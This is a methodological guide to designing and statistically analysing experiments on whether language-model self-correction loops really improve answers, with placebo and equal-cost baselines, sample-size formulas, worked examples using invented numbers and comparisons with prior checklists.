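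When Abbasloo and Cheng removed the content of the opposition, between half and two thirds of the gain disappeared. The change also removed the part of the reward that depended on that content, so the loss can't be attributed to the content alone. An experimenter could separate the two effects by replacing only the opposing argument with filler, while keeping the opposing answer and the reward for judging it.

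## How to design a fair comparison

Before running any experiments, an experimenter should write down whether the study is about value (how the loop compares with other uses of the same budget) or cause (whether the critique's content improves the answers). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) likewise advises evaluators to settle their purpose first, because it affects every later decision.

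Researchers sometimes switch, without noticing, between comparing revised answers with first answers and comparing a self-correction method with rival methods. Kamoi and colleagues cite the original RCI experiments as an example. On arithmetic, those experiments compared revised answers only with first answers, but on web-page tasks they compared RCI with rival methods.

### Six arms on the same questions

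Six arms are enough to study both value and cause. All of them use the same model, test questions and sampling settings.

| Arm | What the model does | Extra calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Answers once | 1 |
| Second draw | Answers again without seeing its first answer | 1 |
| Neutral second pass | Sees its first answer and keeps or changes it | 1 |
| Placebo critique | Does the same after reading a placebo critique | 1 |
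| Own critique | Criticises its first answer, then keeps or changes it | 2 |
| Vote at equal cost | Answers several times, and the most common answer counts | 1 |

The loop with the model's own critique takes three calls, so the vote it is compared with also uses three answers. The single answer and the second draw can serve as two of those answers, so the whole experiment takes seven calls per question.

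If the study counts tokens instead of calls, the vote uses as many answers as can be generated with the loop's token total, which an experimenter can read off a sampling curve like Mirzaei's. Either way, the study should report which resource was equal. In *Form, Not Content?*, for example, an equal budget means the same number of outputs, regardless of prompt length.

Here are invented results for 1,000 questions, of which the model gets 600 right at first.

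| Arm | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | | | 600 |
| Second draw | 120 | 120 | 600 |
| Neutral second pass | 55 | 40 | 615 |
| Placebo critique | 65 | 45 | 620 |
| Own critique | 90 | 50 | 640 |
| Vote among three | 80 | 30 | 650 |

The second draw should score about the same as the single answer, because the two differ only by chance. A clear gap would mean that something else differed, such as the settings or the grading. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test on two samples from the same model.

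The neutral pass adds 1.5 points, which is the effect of going over the question again with the first answer in view. The placebo adds another half point, which is the effect of having critique-like text to respond to. Together they make a second-pass effect of 2 points. The model's own critique scores 2 points above the placebo, which is the content effect. A researcher who compared only the scores before and after would have credited all 4 points to self-correction.

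The vote scores 1 point higher than the critique loop with the same number of calls, so here the loop has a content effect but is not the best use of those calls.

Unlike the totals, the two columns of changed answers show why the model's own critique beat the second draw. The critique corrected only 22.5 percent of the wrong answers, while 30 percent became right in the second draw. But it made only 8 percent of the right answers wrong, compared with 20 percent in the second draw.

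A critique may also contain a complete new solution. Part of the content effect then comes from another sample drawn inside the critique. An experimenter can count how many critiques state a new answer, or add an arm that replaces the critique with an independent solution.

### Rules for prompts and scoring

The model revises every answer, right or wrong. The three revising arms start from the same first answers.

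Experimenters should try the same number of versions of each prompt and choose among them using questions that aren't in the final test. Suppose they try ten equally good revision prompts on 200 questions, and the outcomes for any two prompts differ on 15 percent of the questions. The best of the ten will look about 3 percentage points better than average by luck. If they had tried only one version of the first prompt, that luck would look like a gain from revision. The International Network advises evaluators to document what they changed in each version, why, and how it affected the results.

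The placebo text is an exception, because choosing the version that scores best would favour placebos that contain useful advice. It's better to write the placebo in advance and not change it.

A study meant to find the cause of a gain has to use the same prompt wording in all three revising arms. If the study is meant to measure how useful each method is, each can have the prompt that suits it best, provided all methods get the same amount of tuning.

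*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the noise that remains. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance due to the choice of questions.

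Before the main run, the experimenter also fixes the answer format, the token limits and the program that extracts the answers. An unreadable answer counts as wrong in every arm, and the results should separate changes in content from changes in format, as Chen and colleagues do. Human or model judges should score all outputs with the same instructions and without knowing which arm each output came from. The International Network recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

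Writing the analysis plan in advance keeps experimenters from choosing whichever comparison came out best. İşcan registered the experimental arms and tests beforehand and treated unexpected differences from an earlier stage as new hypotheses. İşcan then tested these hypotheses on the same cases with newly generated programs and left the original programs out of the confirmation.

### Counting every question

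Clinical trials usually analyse patients in the group to which they were assigned, even if some never took the treatment. Leaving those patients out could bias the comparison, because people who stop taking a drug may be sicker than those who continue. The same rule suits self-correction loops in which the model's output determines whether a revision runs. A question still counts in the critique arm if the model approves its first answer and stops, refuses, or runs out of time.

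Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model approves 700 of its 1,000 answers and revises the other 300. The number of right answers among those 300 rises from 90 to 120. Accuracy therefore rises by 10 percentage points on the revised questions but by only 3 across all 1,000.

The result for the 300 questions can still be informative if the experimenter compares all the arms on them. The model selected them before revising, so the selection can't depend on how the revision turned out. But the rise from 90 to 120 could be regression to the mean, since the model may have selected answers that were wrong by bad luck. The second draw on the same 300 questions shows how much of the rise to expect from regression alone.

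The results should always include how often the loop ran. Without that figure, readers would not know that the Reflexion loop on Mirzaei's smallest model never retried an answer.

### How many questions to use

To compare two arms, we look at the discordant pairs, which are the questions that one arm gets right and the other gets wrong. McNemar's test uses only these. The number of questions needed is about

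n = 7.85 × D / δ²

where *D* is the share of discordant pairs and *δ* is the difference in accuracy that the study should be able to detect. The factor 7.85 combines a 5 percent significance level with 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. This is a rearrangement of a formula in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026).

To detect a 3-point difference when 15 percent of pairs are discordant, we need 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.03², or about 1,300 questions. About 195 of these would be discordant, and a 3-point difference means they split 117 to 78. The table gives the number of questions for other cases.

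| Discordant pairs | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 310 |
| 15% | 2,940 | 1,310 | 470 |
| 30% | 5,890 | 2,620 | 940 |

An experimenter can estimate the discordant share from a pilot run. If the model rarely changes its answers, the share will be small and fewer questions will be enough.

The detectable difference is larger than the smallest observed difference that would be significant. With 1,300 questions and 15 percent discordant pairs, an observed difference of about 2.1 points would be significant. But if the true difference were 2.1 points, the study would miss it about half the time.

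By this standard, many self-correction experiments are small. Most of Mirzaei's comparisons, which used 150 questions each, had a standard error of the difference between 1.3 and 3.2 points, so they could reliably detect only differences of about 4 to 9 points or more. In the invented example with 1,000 questions, suppose the model gets 85 right only with its own critique and 65 right only with the placebo. If the critique's content made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the content effect runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points.

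Kotawala (2026) found in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that standard sample-size calculators can underestimate how many questions a paired comparison needs. In one example, with accuracies of 65 and 60 percent, a paired test needed 1,028 questions, but three of the five tools and formulas gave 515 when Kotawala applied the usual adjustment for pairing to their output. The formula above avoids this error because it uses the discordant pairs directly.

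The usual error bars are unreliable for small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. An exact version of McNemar's test avoids that approximation by calculating the coin-toss probabilities directly.

### Variation between questions and between runs

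A model's score can change because the test questions are different or because the model answers the same questions differently from one run to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of variation and found that the variation between runs was usually larger when two models answered the same questions. Averaging several runs can therefore let a study detect much smaller differences.

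In Wang's example using HumanEval, which has 164 problems, a difference between two typical models has to be about 11 points to be significant if their results aren't paired by problem. Pairing the results reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Arimbur found differences of 2 to 4 points between repair and resampling on HumanEval, so those comparisons would probably have needed repeated runs to show whether the differences were significant.

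In each repeat run of the six arms, the model generates a new first answer to each question, and all three revising arms start from that answer. The experimenter averages each arm's scores on each question across the runs and calculates the interval from these averages. Treating five answers to one question as five separate questions would make the interval too narrow.

Related questions, such as several about the same passage, cause a similar problem. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Treating each passage and its questions as a single unit corrects this.

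Running the same questions more times can't make up for having too few questions if the result is meant to apply beyond the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second needs a wider uncertainty interval, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Most claims about self-correction are about the larger population.

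Repeated runs also help check surprising results. *The Self-Correction Illusion* measured its main baseline in one run at temperature zero, so it repeated the measurement five times at a higher temperature on 30 problems. The correction rate varied from 10 to 20 percent between runs and averaged 16.0 percent, close to the original 16.7. This variation could not explain the effect being tested, which was more than 50 percentage points, though it could easily have explained an effect of 5 points.

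### Many comparisons, and claims of no difference

Six arms make 15 possible pairs. If none of the arms differed and the tests were independent, testing every pair at the 5 percent level would give a 54 percent chance of at least one significant result. The tests share data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent.

The simplest protection against chance findings is to name a few main comparisons in advance. In a study of what causes the improvement, the model's own critique should beat both the neutral pass and the placebo. Requiring both results needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because adding a condition can't make a false claim more likely. In a study of whether the critique loop is worth using, the main comparison is between the loop and the vote.

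If a study makes both claims, it can use Holm's correction. The smaller of the two p-values must then be below 0.025, and if it is, the other must be below 0.05. Planning for the stricter threshold raises the number of questions needed from 1,300 to about 1,600. *The Self-Correction Illusion* made 48 comparisons, and 28 remained significant after this correction. For studies with many arms, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single statistical model for all the scores, with the paired test as a special case. The software library *evalci* (2026) provides paired, clustered and corrected tests.

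A nonsignificant difference between two methods doesn't show that they are equally good. In İşcan's comparison, feedback and blind resampling tied at 26 cases each, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 12 cases fewer to 12 more.

To claim equivalence, an experimenter has to decide in advance on a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant. A common test then requires the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie within that margin. With 1,300 questions and 15 percent discordant pairs, the interval extends about 1.8 points to either side. If the critique scored half a point above the placebo, the interval would run from −1.3 to 2.3, which would establish equivalence within 3 points but not within 2. To have an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence when there is no true difference, a study needs about 1,400 questions for a margin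 of 3 points and 3,200 for a margin of 2.

### Comparison with Kamoi and colleagues' checklist

The best-known recommendations for this field are in the 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which separates three questions. Can a model improve its "best-possible" first answers on its own? Can it do so with outside information? Are the final answers better than those from other methods?

"When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?" counts a first answer as the best possible if the model had access to everything that could have helped it at that stage. By that standard, letting a model search the web only when correcting its answer is unfair, because it could have searched before answering. The survey accepts a code interpreter as fair, because it can't easily improve an answer before the model has written some code. It classifies any use of the answer key as unrealistic.

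The checklist and the six-arm protocol agree on most points, including a clear research question, no use of an answer key, a strong first prompt and, in studies of whether self-correction is worth using, strong baselines with comparable compute. They differ on whether a study must show what caused an improvement. For their first two questions, Kamoi and colleagues require only that the final answers improve on the first ones, which might also happen with a neutral second pass or a placebo.

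Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the quality of the feedback directly, for example by how accurately it detects errors. None of the six arms measures this, but an experimenter can record each critique's verdict on the answer, right or wrong, and compare it with the answer key. If the critiques identify most errors and the answers still don't improve, the problem is in the revision step.

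A positive control helps with the same diagnosis. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes conditions known to have an effect, to confirm that the method can detect one. In a self-correction experiment, the experimenter could give the model accurate critiques of a sample of its wrong answers. If these critiques don't help, either the model can't use critiques on this task or the revision prompt is faulty.

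### Costs and objections

With 1,300 questions and seven calls per question, the full protocol takes 9,100 calls per run, or 45,500 for five runs. If a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens per call, a single run uses 182 million tokens. Stopping as soon as a difference looks significant is a poor way to save money, because each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. Kotawala tried a test that allows continual checking, and it roughly doubled the threshold for a significant result.

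No placebo is completely inert or matches a real critique in every respect. İşcan's placebo, for example, differed from the real feedback in exact length, vocabulary and how many numbers it contained. The content effect is therefore relative to the placebo used, and the results should include the placebo's text. If the budget allows, testing two or three placebos shows how much the choice matters.

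Users who only need to know whether the loop is worth its price can leave out the second draw and the placebo, and test the remaining arms on their own tasks at the prices they pay. The neutral pass is still worth keeping, since it takes one extra call instead of two and may work about as well.
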